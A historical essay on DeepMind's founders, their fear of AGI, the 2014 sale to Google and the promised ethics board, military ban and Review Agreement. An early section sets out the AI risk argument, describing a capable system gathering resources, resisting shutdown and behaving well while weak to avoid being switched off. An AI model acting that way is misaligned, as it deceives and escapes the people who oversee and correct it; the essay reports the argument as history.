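# DeepMind's 2014 Sale to Google and the Safety Board It Was Promised

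## How DeepMind was founded by people who feared what they meant to build (2009–2013)

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory, in London in 2010. They aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer system that can do all kinds of intellectual work at least as well as a person. At least one of them, Legg, also thought such a system might wipe out humanity. They sold the company to Google in January 2014. According to press reports, Google promised to set up an ethics and safety board and agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of military and intelligence work. Neither company has published the contract, so the public knows its terms only from journalists and their sources, many of them anonymous. The founders later negotiated with Google for independence but failed to get it. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind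 with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. The ban on military and intelligence work has also ended.

The sale mattered because a company that owns all the shares in a laboratory can appoint and dismiss its directors, set its budget and decide what happens to its inventions. The researchers may keep their own building, name and research programme for years, but only with the parent company's permission, unless a contract says otherwise and somebody can enforce it. This is an ordinary commercial arrangement for a laboratory that makes better speech recognition, but who has the final say matters much more when the laboratory hopes to build a machine cleverer than its owners.

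### AGI and the case for fearing it

The AI programs of 2010 each did one job, such as recognising photographs or playing chess. An AGI, by TIME's short definition, could do practically any cognitive task a human can. There is also no obvious reason for it to stop at the human level. Hodson points out in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for the magazine *1843*, that a brain has to fit inside a skull and run on the little energy a body supplies, while a program can use as many processors as its owner can buy.

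The argument that AGI might kill people starts from the observation that a machine can be clever without having good aims, so a very capable system could pursue almost any goal, including one that its designers had specified badly. Most goals are easier to reach with more computers, energy and raw materials, and very hard to reach once the machine is switched off. A capable system would therefore have reasons to gather resources and resist interference, whatever its goal. People need some of those same resources to live, so the system could kill them without hating them. It might also behave well while it was weak to avoid being shut down, and good behaviour in the laboratory would then prove little.

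In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design an even better machine, because designing machines is intellectual work. That machine could then design a better one, and so on, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". If this happened quickly, nobody would have time to correct a mistake.

Even some people who took the danger seriously objected to this last step. Legg said in 2011 that the humans who understood the first human-level system would probably scale it up well before the machine could do so itself, and that what came next "could be very fast, could be impossible". Holden Karnofsky made a related point to Jaan Tallinn, who became one of DeepMind's early investors, in a May 2011 conversation published by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011). Karnofsky expected people working with computers to outdo people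 alone, including in the study of intelligence, long before computers did so unaided. He thought new tools might well make the safety theory of 2011 obsolete before anybody had an AGI to apply it to. None of this could be tested at the time, and most of the field did not think it worth arguing about. Legg wrote that most AI researchers he talked to about AGI safety thought the idea was "nuts", including some who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades.

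### Three founders, and one who wrote down the odds

Hassabis grew up in north London and at 13 was the second-best chess player in the world for his age. As a teenager he programmed *Theme Park*, a simulation game that sold 15m copies. He started his own games studio, Elixir, in 1998, closed it in 2005 after several games flopped, and went to University College London (UCL) for a doctorate in neuroscience. According to Hodson, all of this was preparation for AGI, and an understanding of the brain was the last thing Hassabis needed before he could begin. Suleyman was a friend from Hassabis's schooldays. Legg, a New Zealander, was a researcher at UCL's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, and his writing gives the clearest view of what a founder of DeepMind believed about the danger of AGI before the company existed.

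Most of Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), is mathematics. It studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns to behave optimally in any environment where a general agent can, but that cannot be built because it needs infinite computing power. The last chapter discusses machines that might be built. Legg multiplied the roughly 10¹⁴ synapses of the human cortex by a firing rate of about 100 per second to get a crude estimate of the brain's capacity, 10¹⁶ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁵, and engineers were already designing machines ten times faster. Legg reckoned that if his estimate was a hundred times too low, the wait for a computer with the brain's capacity would be ten years. He did not claim this proved that AGI was coming, but he argued that even a small chance of something so consequential was worth preparing for early,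 because once it looked likely there would be no time left to think it through.

In 2011 an interviewer for the discussion site LessWrong asked Legg by which years he put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10%, 50% and 90%. He answered "2018, 2028, 2050". He told TIME that the 2028 date long predated the interview. On the last day of 2011 he wrote that his forecast was unchanged, a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". The interviewer also asked how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction. Legg thought humans would probably go extinct eventually, with technology playing some part. For extinction within about a year of human-level AI, his answer was "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%. I don't think anybody has a good estimate of this." He ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered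 pathogen close behind. He wanted more people to worry, but thought an arms race might result if large companies or governments began "to secretly panic".

Hassabis and Legg met at UCL, and by 2009 Legg was lecturing in public on superintelligent machines. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) summarised his talk "Machine Super Intelligence", which he gave to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London on 31 October. The events site Upcoming announced a talk with the same title, and the last question on its programme was whether building such a machine was a good idea.

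Legg's closing slide at Birkbeck described the early 2020s. Desktop computers would run at a petaflop (10¹⁵ operations per second), researchers would have powerful learning algorithms, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would be working on brain-like AGI designs, and the promising ones would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than a desktop. An almost human-level program run on one of those might become superintelligent, with unpredictable results. There would be no practical theory of "Friendly AI", meaning AI that is reliably safe for people however intelligent it becomes. Wood could think of two responses. One was to move researchers out of AGI and into safety, which looked very hard when so many groups worked independently. The other was to trust that AGI would take longer, which Wood thought reckless. Legg and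 Hassabis instead chose to build AGI themselves.

Hassabis was outside the circle of futurists around Legg's ideas, according to *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a history of DeepMind that draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him. But the book reports that he shared their assumption that AI would be safest as a "singleton", a single project with no close rival. He imagined elite scientists working together at a secluded research centre to create superintelligence carefully, with the Manhattan Project as one of his models.

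### Who paid, and what they wanted

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and DeepMind's first large investor, had a different fear. He funded the Singularity Summit, a conference named after futurists' word for the upheaval they expect AGI to bring. At the 2009 summit, he said his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline.

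Hassabis spoke at the next summit, in San Francisco in August 2010. He proposed that AGI should imitate the methods by which the brain processes information. Writing out rules for thought had not worked, he said, and copying the brain's wiring cell by cell meant studying the wrong level. According to Hodson, the lecture was a pretext, and Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with Thiel. That account of his motives is second-hand (Hodson interviewed 25 people, most of them anonymously, and Hassabis declined to be one of them), but Thiel did invest. DeepMind was officially founded on 15 November 2010. One of its founders was concerned about safety, but 70% of its opening capital (£1.4m of £2m) came from Thiel, who wanted AGI sooner. Mallaby reports that by late 2012 Thiel would put in no more, because DeepMind had become too expensive and, to his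 taste, too mainstream.

Jaan Tallinn's views were closer to Legg's. He was an Estonian programmer who had co-founded the file-sharing service Kazaa and then Skype (Fortune, 2020). In August 2011 he told a physics conference in Copenhagen that an AI superior to humans would wipe them out, and that he had no doubt one was coming in the near future. A blogger in the audience reported this the next day in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). Tallinn has said that his fund did not invest in DeepMind's first round, but joined the second and third and ended with about 1% of the company. He was also a director, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

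In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023), Tallinn explained why he invested in AI despite those fears: "I want to displace money that doesn't care." The introduction to a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, adds that he wanted a seat at the table in organisations that might take on too much risk. The first reason doesn't fit DeepMind well. Displacement works if a company needs a fixed sum and turns other investors away once it has it. A company that takes both Thiel's money and Tallinn's has more money and gets to AGI faster. A board seat was more promising, since a director sees the plans and can object to them. But a holder of 1% cannot outvote anybody, and a director keeps the seat only as long as the shareholders want.

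Elon Musk, who ran SpaceX and Tesla, was another early investor and asked for less. In June 2014, after the sale, he told CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on artificial intelligence rather than to make money, because he thought it could have a dangerous outcome.

### The argument for building it first

None of the founders published their reasoning as a formal argument. The steps below come mainly from what Legg wrote between 2008 and 2011, plus Hassabis's idea of a single leading project.

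1. People can build AGI and probably will within a few decades. This rests on Legg's forecasts, and so on the assumption that faster computers and a better grasp of how brains learn will be enough.
2. Somebody will build it whether or not careful people take part. That holds only if nobody can halt the research or coordinate it across the many places where it goes on.
3. The first powerful AGI will matter far more than the ones after it. Here the hidden premise is a lasting lead. If several laboratories arrive within months of one another, coming first is worth much less.
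4. A careful team's AGI is less likely to kill people than a careless team's. For this, safety has to be something that a team can work out while it builds, and the careful people have to remain in charge.
5. A company can get there first. It needs investors and owners who will supply the money and leave decisions about safety alone.

The conclusion is that careful people should start a company and try to build AGI before anyone else does.

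Legg defended the middle of this chain in 2008 against Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, then the main organisation working on the danger. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky described giving up his own early plans to build AGI once he saw what they would have done. He argued that a design that was safer than its rivals but still unsafe would kill everyone just the same. He suspected that researchers who said a careless project would overtake them could picture losing the race far more vividly than making a mistake themselves. He thought the only safe course was to wait until one knew that a design was safe.

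In the discussion that followed, Legg replied that the plan was to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", since later ones probably would not count. He argued that Yudkowsky's group was unlikely to finish first, because it was small, had chosen a harder version of the problem and allowed itself fewer methods. If it didn't finish first, its work was unlikely to affect anything. Legg expected somebody to switch on a superintelligent machine, and he preferred one "that will only probably kill us" to one whose makers had never considered safety. Another commenter answered that there was no point in finishing sooner without knowing that the plan would lead to a good outcome.

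Much of this disagreement depends on whether safety has degrees. Suppose, for illustration, that a careless team's AGI would end in catastrophe nine times in ten and a careful team's six times in ten. A careful team with a one-in-three chance of finishing first then lowers the overall risk from 90% to 80%. Yudkowsky thought of safety as a small target that one either hits or misses. If care without a real solution only lowers the figure from 90% to 89%, the same team reduces the overall risk by a third of a percentage point, and a slightly faster race could cancel that gain. Legg's worry about a secret panic among companies and governments supports this objection, because a start-up that shows AGI to be within reach might set off that panic. His argument works only if the team's care reduces the risk by more than hurrying everyone else raises it, and in 2010 nobody could measure either effect.

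In 2011 Legg called the timing of safety work a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody could make a thing safe without some idea of how it would work. On his blog in 2009 he had sketched a parent organisation that would back several AGI teams, much as a venture capital fund does, and develop general ideas about safety in the background. When one team began to make serious progress, the focus would shift to making that team's design as safe as possible. This is sensible engineering, but it puts most of the safety work at the end, when the system is closest to being valuable and there is the most to lose by delaying. Somebody must then have the authority to change the priorities, and in Legg's sketch the parent organisation existed for that purpose.

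Hassabis and Suleyman did not necessarily share Legg's numbers. The founders' joint statement came a year after the sale, when all three worked for Google. In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) wrote that they had for years been "standing up for the idea" that AI safety and ethics deserved serious thought. They also wrote that human-level AI would take a generation of talented researchers, which would leave the field some time for the "subtle safety and ethical questions". A generation from 2015 runs to about 2040, well past the year to which Legg had given even odds. The founders may have disagreed, or they may have chosen milder words for the public because they worked for Google.

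### What DeepMind could do by 2013

The company worked mostly on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually chooses the rewarded actions more often. In December 2013 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which applied the method to seven video games from the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s. The program received the pixels on the screen, the score and the list of possible joystick moves, but no description of objects in the games, such as balls or bats.

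A neural network (layers of simple computing units whose connections change with training) looked at the last four frames and estimated, for each possible move, how much score would follow from it. Write Q(s, a) for the estimated value of making move a in situation s. After each move the program saw the points it had actually won, r, and the new situation, s′, and training pushed the old estimate towards

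r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

that is, the points just won plus the value of the best next move, with γ, a number slightly below one, making distant points count for less than immediate ones. The program also stored its recent experience, up to a million frames, and trained on random samples from the store, so that it did not learn only from whatever had just happened. Hassabis had told the Singularity Summit in 2010 that the brain learns by replaying experiences during sleep, and that AI researchers should copy it.

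The program beat all earlier learning methods on six of the seven games and an expert human player on three: *Breakout*, *Enduro* and *Pong*. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, it averaged 168 points against the human's 31. It was far behind in games that require longer-term planning, scoring 1,952 points in *Q\*bert* against the human's 18,900. The paper was striking because the program's design and settings stayed the same for all seven games. Earlier game programs had generally relied on people to choose which features of the screen mattered, but this one learned each game from raw input.

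Two years earlier, the LessWrong interviewer had asked Legg which milestone would convince him that human-level AI was at most five years away. Legg said it would be close when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from what it perceived and apply its understanding of one game to another. DeepMind now had a modest version of the first ability but not the second. The researchers trained a new network for each game, so nothing a network learned from *Breakout* carried over to *Pong*.

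## The sale to Google and the promises attached to it (2013–2014)

Hassabis had already spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google when the Atari paper came out that December, according to Hodson. The paper therefore cannot have started the talks, though *Google's Intelligence Designer* (2014), a profile of Hassabis for MIT Technology Review, correctly places the purchase shortly after DeepMind demonstrated its game-playing software. Google was buying a group of researchers and a plan, and the founders had most of a year to decide what they wanted in return.

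### Google, Facebook and Musk

Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive, drove the purchase himself. Hassabis confirms this in a Fortune interview, *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), and also credits Google's head of search at the time. Page may have first heard about DeepMind from Elon Musk. Time's *The Control Key* (2023), an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, describes a conversation with Hassabis that left Musk thinking AI might really be dangerous. Musk then invested $5m in DeepMind. A few weeks later he described the company to Page, at whose house in Palo Alto he often stayed.

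Musk and Page went on to quarrel about AI. Page asked why it should matter if machines overtook people, since that would only be the next stage of evolution. When Musk objected, Page called him a "specist", meaning someone biased towards his own species. Fortune (2023), retelling the account by Musk's biographer Isaacson, places one of these arguments at Musk's birthday celebration in 2013. Page might tell the story differently. If it is roughly right, though, DeepMind's founders were negotiating with a man who did not share Legg's fear and might not have counted the replacement of humans by machines as a loss. That would be a reason to want terms in writing rather than rely on his goodwill, though Hassabis may not have known Page's views at the time.

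Facebook also wanted DeepMind, but the accounts of its interest are hard to reconcile. The Guardian's *Google acquires UK artificial intelligence startup Deepmind for £400m* (2014) cites Forbes for a failed Facebook attempt in December 2012, more than a year before the sale. Fortune reports that Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), and chose Google. Facebook may have approached DeepMind twice, or only once, with the date misreported. The founders would have had much more bargaining power with a live rival offer in late 2013, which would have let them walk away from Google, than with a bid that had collapsed a year earlier.

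Musk heard at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy DeepMind, and *The control key* describes him as dismayed. He told Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry", according to Business Insider, which draws on Isaacson. He and Luke Nosek, another co-founder of PayPal, then tried to raise the money to buy DeepMind themselves. By then Hassabis had been working out terms with Google for months, and Musk and Nosek's bid never reached DeepMind's board.

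A safety board was apparently a condition of the sale. Shead (2016), writing for Business Insider, reported that the founders would agree to the acquisition only if Google promised to look into the ethics of the technology it was buying. They could demand this because they still owned something Google wanted. After the sale, they would have to rely on the contract and Google's wish to keep them and their staff.

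On 26 January 2014, Gannes (2014) broke the news of the deal on the technology site Re/code, in *Google to Buy Artificial Intelligence Startup DeepMind for $400M*. Google confirmed the purchase only after Re/code asked about it. Her sources said Google was buying DeepMind largely for its staff. DeepMind's website was a single landing page, and outsiders knew so little about the company that Gannes named Jaan Tallinn as a founder and left out Suleyman.

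### Four hundred million of what?

Gannes put the price at $400m. Google would not comment on the figure, and Business Insider's *Google To Buy Artificial Intelligence Company DeepMind* pointed out that Re/code did not disclose its source. The next day the Guardian reported £400m, or about $650m, and added a note that it had corrected the price. The Independent's *Google buys UK artificial intelligence start-up DeepMind for £400m* also changed its price. Its headline first gave £242m, the sterling value of $400m, and about three hours later gave £400m. The text still credited the number to Re/code, which had reported the price in dollars.

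Most of the gap between $400m and $650m probably comes from confusing pounds with dollars, since everybody agreed on the number 400. At the exchange rate in the Independent's first version, about $1.65 to the pound, £400m is roughly $660m, which newspapers rounded to $650m. The same confusion of dates and currencies explains why MIT Technology Review's profile gives $628m under the headline but "$650 million at the time" in the text. By December 2014, when the profile appeared, the pound had fallen to about $1.57, and £400m at that rate is $628m.

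Other figures are harder to explain. Fortune's interviewer put the price at about $500m, as did Business Insider in its account of Musk's bid, but no currency conversion of 400 million produces that figure. Hodson gives $600m. Some of the money was an earn-out, which depended on the founders and early employees staying for years. The totals may differ because people counted those payments differently, but this is a guess. The best-supported figure is £400m, which the Guardian adopted as a correction and MIT Technology Review and others later repeated, but neither company confirmed it in January 2014.

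DeepMind had 50 to 75 employees and no commercial product, according to a report by Jason Inofuentes of Ars Technica that Afflictor's *An Ethics Board Will Have The Authority* reproduces. At £400m, Google paid roughly £5m to £8m per employee. Hodson reports that Thiel and the other early investors made a 5,000% return, which would turn Thiel's original £1.4m into about £71m.

### Why sell a company that had money?

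According to Hodson, Hassabis did not need to sell. DeepMind had "plenty of cash on hand", and he had sketched out a plan for the company to pay for its research by designing games. He was also reluctant to give up a company he had built. If this is right, the founders chose to accept the risk of having an owner, and the promises they obtained have to be judged against the option of staying independent.

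But DeepMind's cash in the bank in 2013 doesn't show that it could have paid for the research it wanted to do. Mallaby reports that Thiel had refused to put in more money by late 2012, partly because the company had become too expensive. Without the sale to Google, DeepMind would have had to keep looking for new investors. The games plan was also unreliable, since Hassabis had already closed one games studio after several flops, and a laboratory can't budget for a hit like *Theme Park*. Costs later outgrew anything a small company could have raised easily. By Hodson's figures, DeepMind spent £200m on staff alone in 2017, half of what Google had reportedly paid for the whole company. An independent DeepMind might have grown more slowly and spent less, but it would then have had to give up the aim of getting to AGI first or find a cheap way of getting there.

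Hassabis has explained the sale more than once, and his emphasis has changed. When he spoke at the British Museum in November 2015, an audience member accused him of having "taken the Yankee dollar". According to Bell (2015), in *Will smart machines out-create us?*, he replied that DeepMind had joined Google partly because senior people there thought its ethics committee was a good idea. In his 2026 interview with Fortune, he talked mostly about Google's enormous computing power, which he thought would speed up progress towards AGI. He said the founders knew they were "sort of underselling", but that he cared about the mission more than the money. He also told Page that DeepMind might turn out to be the most important company Google had ever bought.

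Hassabis was working for Google when he made both statements, and either may be incomplete. They are compatible, but they explain different parts of the decision. Computing power was a reason to join a very large technology company, because more machines allowed more experiments and larger networks. But Facebook also had large data centres and, by Fortune's account, offered more money. The founders' reason for taking the lower offer must therefore be something that Google had and Facebook lacked, such as more computers, a chief executive they preferred or a willingness to accept their conditions. Their refusal of a higher price is better evidence than anything Hassabis said afterwards, because it cost them money, but it does not show which of these reasons mattered to them.

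The founders also had a financial motive to sell. Hodson estimates that Hassabis's stock from the deal was worth about £100m. People can care about a mission and also want to be rich, and it would have been easy for the founders to talk themselves into a sale that served both aims.

The argument for building AGI first had depended on owners who would provide money and not interfere in decisions about safety. Google clearly had the money, and the founders tried to use the promises to ensure that it would not interfere.

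### The safety board

News of the board came out with news of the sale. The technology news site The Information reported it first, citing unnamed sources. According to The Guardian's summary of that report, Google would set up an artificial intelligence ethics board "to ensure the technology is not abused". Google declined to give specifics. On 30 January, Bosker (2014) wrote in *An Ethics Board Could Be Humanity's Salvation* that HuffPost had confirmed the story, and described an "AI safety and ethics review board" that would ensure the technology was developed safely. She did not get this from Google's spokesman, who would say only that the company had bought DeepMind.

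Google almost certainly agreed to some kind of board. Hassabis referred to it publicly in 2015, and 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* had picked up the same plan from MIT Technology Review's profile of him. The board's powers are less certain, and reports describe them very differently. According to Shead, Google promised only to "look into the ethics" of what it was buying. A purely advisory committee would satisfy that promise. In Afflictor's extract from Ars Technica, which also relies on The Information, the board has "the authority to determine how Google is allowed to implement" AI research, which would let it forbid a product.

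Suppose Google wanted to use a DeepMind system to decide which advertisements people see, and the board thought the system manipulated them. Under Shead's version, the board could object, but Google could go ahead anyway. Under the Ars Technica version, Google would have to stop or change the system until the board agreed. The board's advice would work as a safeguard only while Google was willing to follow it, whereas a veto might work even when Google was unwilling. Readers of the 2014 coverage could reasonably have believed either version, because every journalist was paraphrasing a contract that none of them had published.

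### The Review Agreement

Hodson published a fuller account of the board's powers in 2019, reporting that DeepMind and Google had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition. Senior barristers in London drew it up. Hodson's source was one unnamed person "familiar with the transaction", and no earlier report had mentioned the contract.

As Hodson describes it, the agreement would work roughly like this:

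1. Google buys DeepMind and becomes its sole shareholder. DeepMind carries on with its research, and Google pays for it.
2. At some unknown date DeepMind creates AGI. The agreement covers the core technology "whenever it may be created", so it sets no deadline after which Google is free of it.
3. Control of that core technology goes to a governing panel, the Ethics Board. Google cannot take control of it alone, although it owns the company that built it.

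Under the arrangement, Google would own the shares and receive any profit, but the panel would control AGI, the one invention that DeepMind's founders thought could be catastrophic. These terms also suited a buyer, because most people in the industry in 2014 considered AGI a remote possibility, and giving up control of it took away nothing Google could use at the time. Google could use DeepMind's research on speech or advertising in the meantime. The founders, who expected AGI within decades, were bargaining for the part of the company that they valued most and that Google may have valued least. Disagreement about the odds of a future event often makes a contract easier to sign, since each side thinks it is getting the better deal.

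That reading assumes that the panel's control covered only AGI. Hodson also writes that the deal prevented Google from "unilaterally taking control of the company's intellectual property", which could include work well short of AGI. The narrow and broad descriptions may refer to the same clause. If they do, the scope of the panel's control would depend largely on what the contract meant by core AGI technology and who would decide that DeepMind had built it, neither of which Hodson reports.

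Hodson's source insisted that the board was far from cosmetic and gave DeepMind "solid legal backing". Another source, close to both companies, told him that all three founders sat on it. Their membership meant the board would probably not approve whatever Google wanted, but also that it would not be independent of DeepMind. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement and said only that "ethics oversight and governance has been a priority for us from the earliest days".

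It is reasonable to believe that an agreement of that name existed. The account gives the contract's title, the barristers and the date, which a person who had seen the document would know, and DeepMind had every chance to deny it and did not. However, companies often refuse to discuss contracts, including contracts that say less than a journalist has heard. The source may also have had a motive to make the founders' position sound strong in 2019, when, as Hodson wrote, the question of who controlled DeepMind was coming to a head. The agreement's legal force is much less certain, because its only description comes from one person who wanted to stay anonymous.

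### The military ban

Hassabis, who was in a position to know, described the military ban himself. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, an essay Alex Turner wrote after leaving Google DeepMind in June 2026, quotes Hassabis as saying the acquisition agreement specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Turner is an angry former employee, but the quotation matches what Hassabis said elsewhere. At the British Museum in November 2015, straight after mentioning the ethics committee, Hassabis said, "We had already ruled out obvious things such as military or intelligence applications." He was then a vice-president of engineering at Google, so inventing a restriction on his employer in public would have been quite a risk, and Google would have had an obvious interest in correcting him.

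In the 2015 remark, "We had ruled out" could mean that DeepMind had its own policy, which a new owner could change, or that Google had accepted the restriction. If Hassabis described the contract accurately, the words Turner quotes show that the restriction was a contract term. Time's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* also describes it as a concession by Google, saying that Hassabis "extracted a pledge" from the company when he joined and that the pledge no longer holds.

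Time described the pledge as covering "military or weapons purposes", but Hassabis said it covered military or intelligence purposes. A spy agency's use of a DeepMind program to pick faces out of surveillance footage would break the ban as Hassabis worded it, but perhaps not as Time did. His wording is the better guide because he negotiated the deal. It covers only technology "coming out of DeepMind", so it did not restrict what the rest of Google could build or sell.

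The ban seems to have become public later than the safety board. Neither Gannes nor the Guardian mentioned it when reporting the sale, although the Guardian noted that Google had just bought Boston Dynamics, a robotics company with US military contracts. Hassabis was talking openly about the ban by November 2015 at the latest.

### London and a separate existence

The promise to keep DeepMind in London is the easiest to check, because the company's location was public. Almost two years after the sale, Hassabis told his British Museum audience that Google had invested in the research team at King's Cross and that "the whole of DeepMind is still UK-side". The evidence that staying in London was a condition of the sale is less direct. *Book Review*, a Substack essay on Mallaby's history, lists a London headquarters among the conditions, and Hodson writes that Hassabis had always insisted on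 staying there. Hassabis had a practical reason and a patriotic one, which was to show that somebody could build a deep technology company in Britain. Thiel had compared investing in AI in the UK to investing in Cambodia.

Distance from California probably helped DeepMind keep its own habits and staff, but it gave DeepMind no legal power, since a parent company can instruct an office in London as easily as one nearby.

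The promise that DeepMind would remain separate is vaguer. Hodson made the strongest version of the claim in 2019, without naming a source, writing that DeepMind would "operate as a separate entity" and have Google's cash and computers "without losing control". *Book Review* uses the milder phrase "degree of independence". In 2015 Hassabis himself used the term "semi-autonomous unit", which a company's management can create or end without anyone else's approval. These phrases could describe anything from a legally protected subsidiary to a department whose manager allows it some freedom.

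There was an early sign that the looser meaning was closer to the truth. *More on DeepMind*, an item listed by Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society, has a headline about the start-up working directly with Google's search team. DeepMind could do that and still be a separate company, but the headline suggests that Google expected something useful from its purchase well before AGI.

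### What people made of it in January 2014

Few outsiders knew what to think of a company that made its buyer set up an ethics board. Bosker took the danger seriously and presented the news alongside Legg's 2011 remarks about human extinction. Yudkowsky's organisation, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was interested but careful. In its newsletter, it called the board "rumored", reminded readers that Legg had written a thesis on superintelligence, and added that he was far from the only safety-conscious person at DeepMind. People who had spent years failing to interest the industry in safety found it remarkable that one of the world's largest companies might have accepted it as a condition of a deal.

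The most useful response came from two philosophers, Lin and Selinger (2014), who asked in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* what DeepMind was so worried about. Nobody outside could tell whether the board was a basic precaution or a last desperate attempt to save humanity. They compared DeepMind to a gun seller who wants to know that the buyer will be a responsible owner. They also suggested that Google, given its recent purchases, might be assembling an army of robots, but allowed that it might only want a better search engine. They could hardly have put the question about DeepMind's worries that way if the military ban had been widely known.

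Lin and Selinger also explained why companies tend to avoid such reviews. A company that looks into ethical problems beyond what the law requires may lose plausible deniability and invite lawsuits. If a board warns in writing that a product could hurt people and the company sells it anyway, a court could read the warning. Google therefore took on a legal risk by agreeing to a board, at least if the board put anything in writing. This also gave Google a reason to keep the board's work secret, or to keep the board from doing much.

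Patrick Lin thought an ethics board "should merely raise the potential issues" that software designers might not think of, according to Stanford CIS. That is a sensible job for a board that reviews ordinary products, whose designers mean well and will fix a problem once somebody points it out. It is a poor fit for the problem that worried Legg, in which the people in charge might know about the danger and press on because a rival was close behind. If Hodson's source was right, the founders had bargained for a board that could refuse. Lin's description was closer to what companies normally mean by an ethics board, and Google had not publicly committed to more.

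The evidence for the five promises is uneven:

| Promise | Source and date | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety board | Unnamed sources, January 2014; Hassabis by name, 2015 | Strong that Google agreed to a board; weak on its powers |
| Military ban | Hassabis by name, by November 2015; contract wording quoted by Turner | Strong, though the contract is unpublished |
| London base | Hassabis by name on the fact, 2015; Hodson and *Book Review* on the demand | Strong that DeepMind stayed; moderate that the deal required it |
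| Separate operation | Hassabis by name ("semi-autonomous"), 2015; Hodson, no named source, 2019 | Moderate for day-to-day freedom; weak for legal separation |
| Review Agreement | One unnamed source in Hodson, 2019 | Moderate that it existed; weak on its legal force |

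## What became of the safety board and of the panels that followed it (2014–2019)

The safety board met on 14 August 2015, more than eighteen months after the sale, and apparently never again. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history of the race to build AI, gives the date. Three unnamed people familiar with the meeting told the reporters it took place in a conference room outside Elon Musk's office at SpaceX.

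### The meeting at SpaceX

ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), a longer printing of the same article, names some of the people who attended. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, were there with the company's chairman, Eric Schmidt. DeepMind's founders reported on their work. The outsiders included Musk, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher who studies existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future).

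According to the Times, DeepMind's founders had insisted on an independent board of technologists and ethicists, and Facebook, the higher bidder, would not agree to their conditions. The group at SpaceX hardly fits that description. Three of those present ran Google, and the founders worked for it. Musk had owned part of DeepMind until Google bought him out, and had tried to stop the sale. Of the people the article names, Ord was the only ethicist and the only one with no obvious business interest in technology.

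The founders told the board that they were pushing ahead with the technology and knew it carried serious risks. Suleyman then gave a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He warned that AI could cause an explosion of disinformation, and that the public would accuse Google of stealing their livelihoods as AI replaced jobs. He argued that Google would have to share its wealth with people who could no longer find work, through a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, employed or not). Musk agreed with him. Schmidt thought the worries were completely overblown, and Page said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed.

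Nobody in the room could have settled that argument in 2015, and it was only loosely related to the founders' original reason for wanting a board, which was to decide who controls AGI. The members may also have discussed control of AGI. The Times relied on three people's recollections eight years later, and a quarrel about redistributing Google's money is easier to remember than a discussion of procedure. But no published account, including the Times's, mentions a vote, a proposal or a product that needed approval. DeepMind's best-known program at the time played Atari games. If the outsiders had wanted to restrain the company, they would have had to persuade Page and Schmidt, who had just told them there was little to worry about.

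Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, gives a shorter account drawn from his biography of Musk. He says Page agreed to create a "safety council" with Musk as a member, and that its only meeting was at SpaceX. Musk came away thinking the council was basically bullshit. Isaacson gives no date, but he describes the meeting before Musk's May 2015 meeting with President Obama. If that order is chronological, the council met more than two months earlier than the Times reports. The Times is probably right, because it gives an exact day and had three sources, and Isaacson may have told events out of order.

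### How two of the board's members came to fund a rival

In the summer of 2015 Musk was already planning a competitor to DeepMind. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he helped to found. In May, Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, suggested to Musk that somebody other than Google ought to build advanced AI first. In June he sent Musk a plan for a new laboratory. He said that even public support from Musk would help with recruiting, and proposed holding back a letter on regulation until the project was under way. Musk replied "Agree on all" on 24 June, seven weeks before he hosted DeepMind's safety board.

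The failed meeting therefore cannot have given Musk the idea for OpenAI, though it may have convinced him that he had no other way to influence Google. Musk gave a different cause in April 2026, when he testified that OpenAI existed because Page had once called him a "specieist" (Fortune, 2026). Isaacson dates the insult to Musk's birthday party in 2013, but the Times, which spoke to two of the guests, dates it to the party in July 2015. If the Times is right, Musk had agreed to Altman's plan before Page insulted him. Musk was also suing OpenAI for betraying its mission to benefit mankind, so he had reason to describe its origin as a dispute about the fate of humanity.

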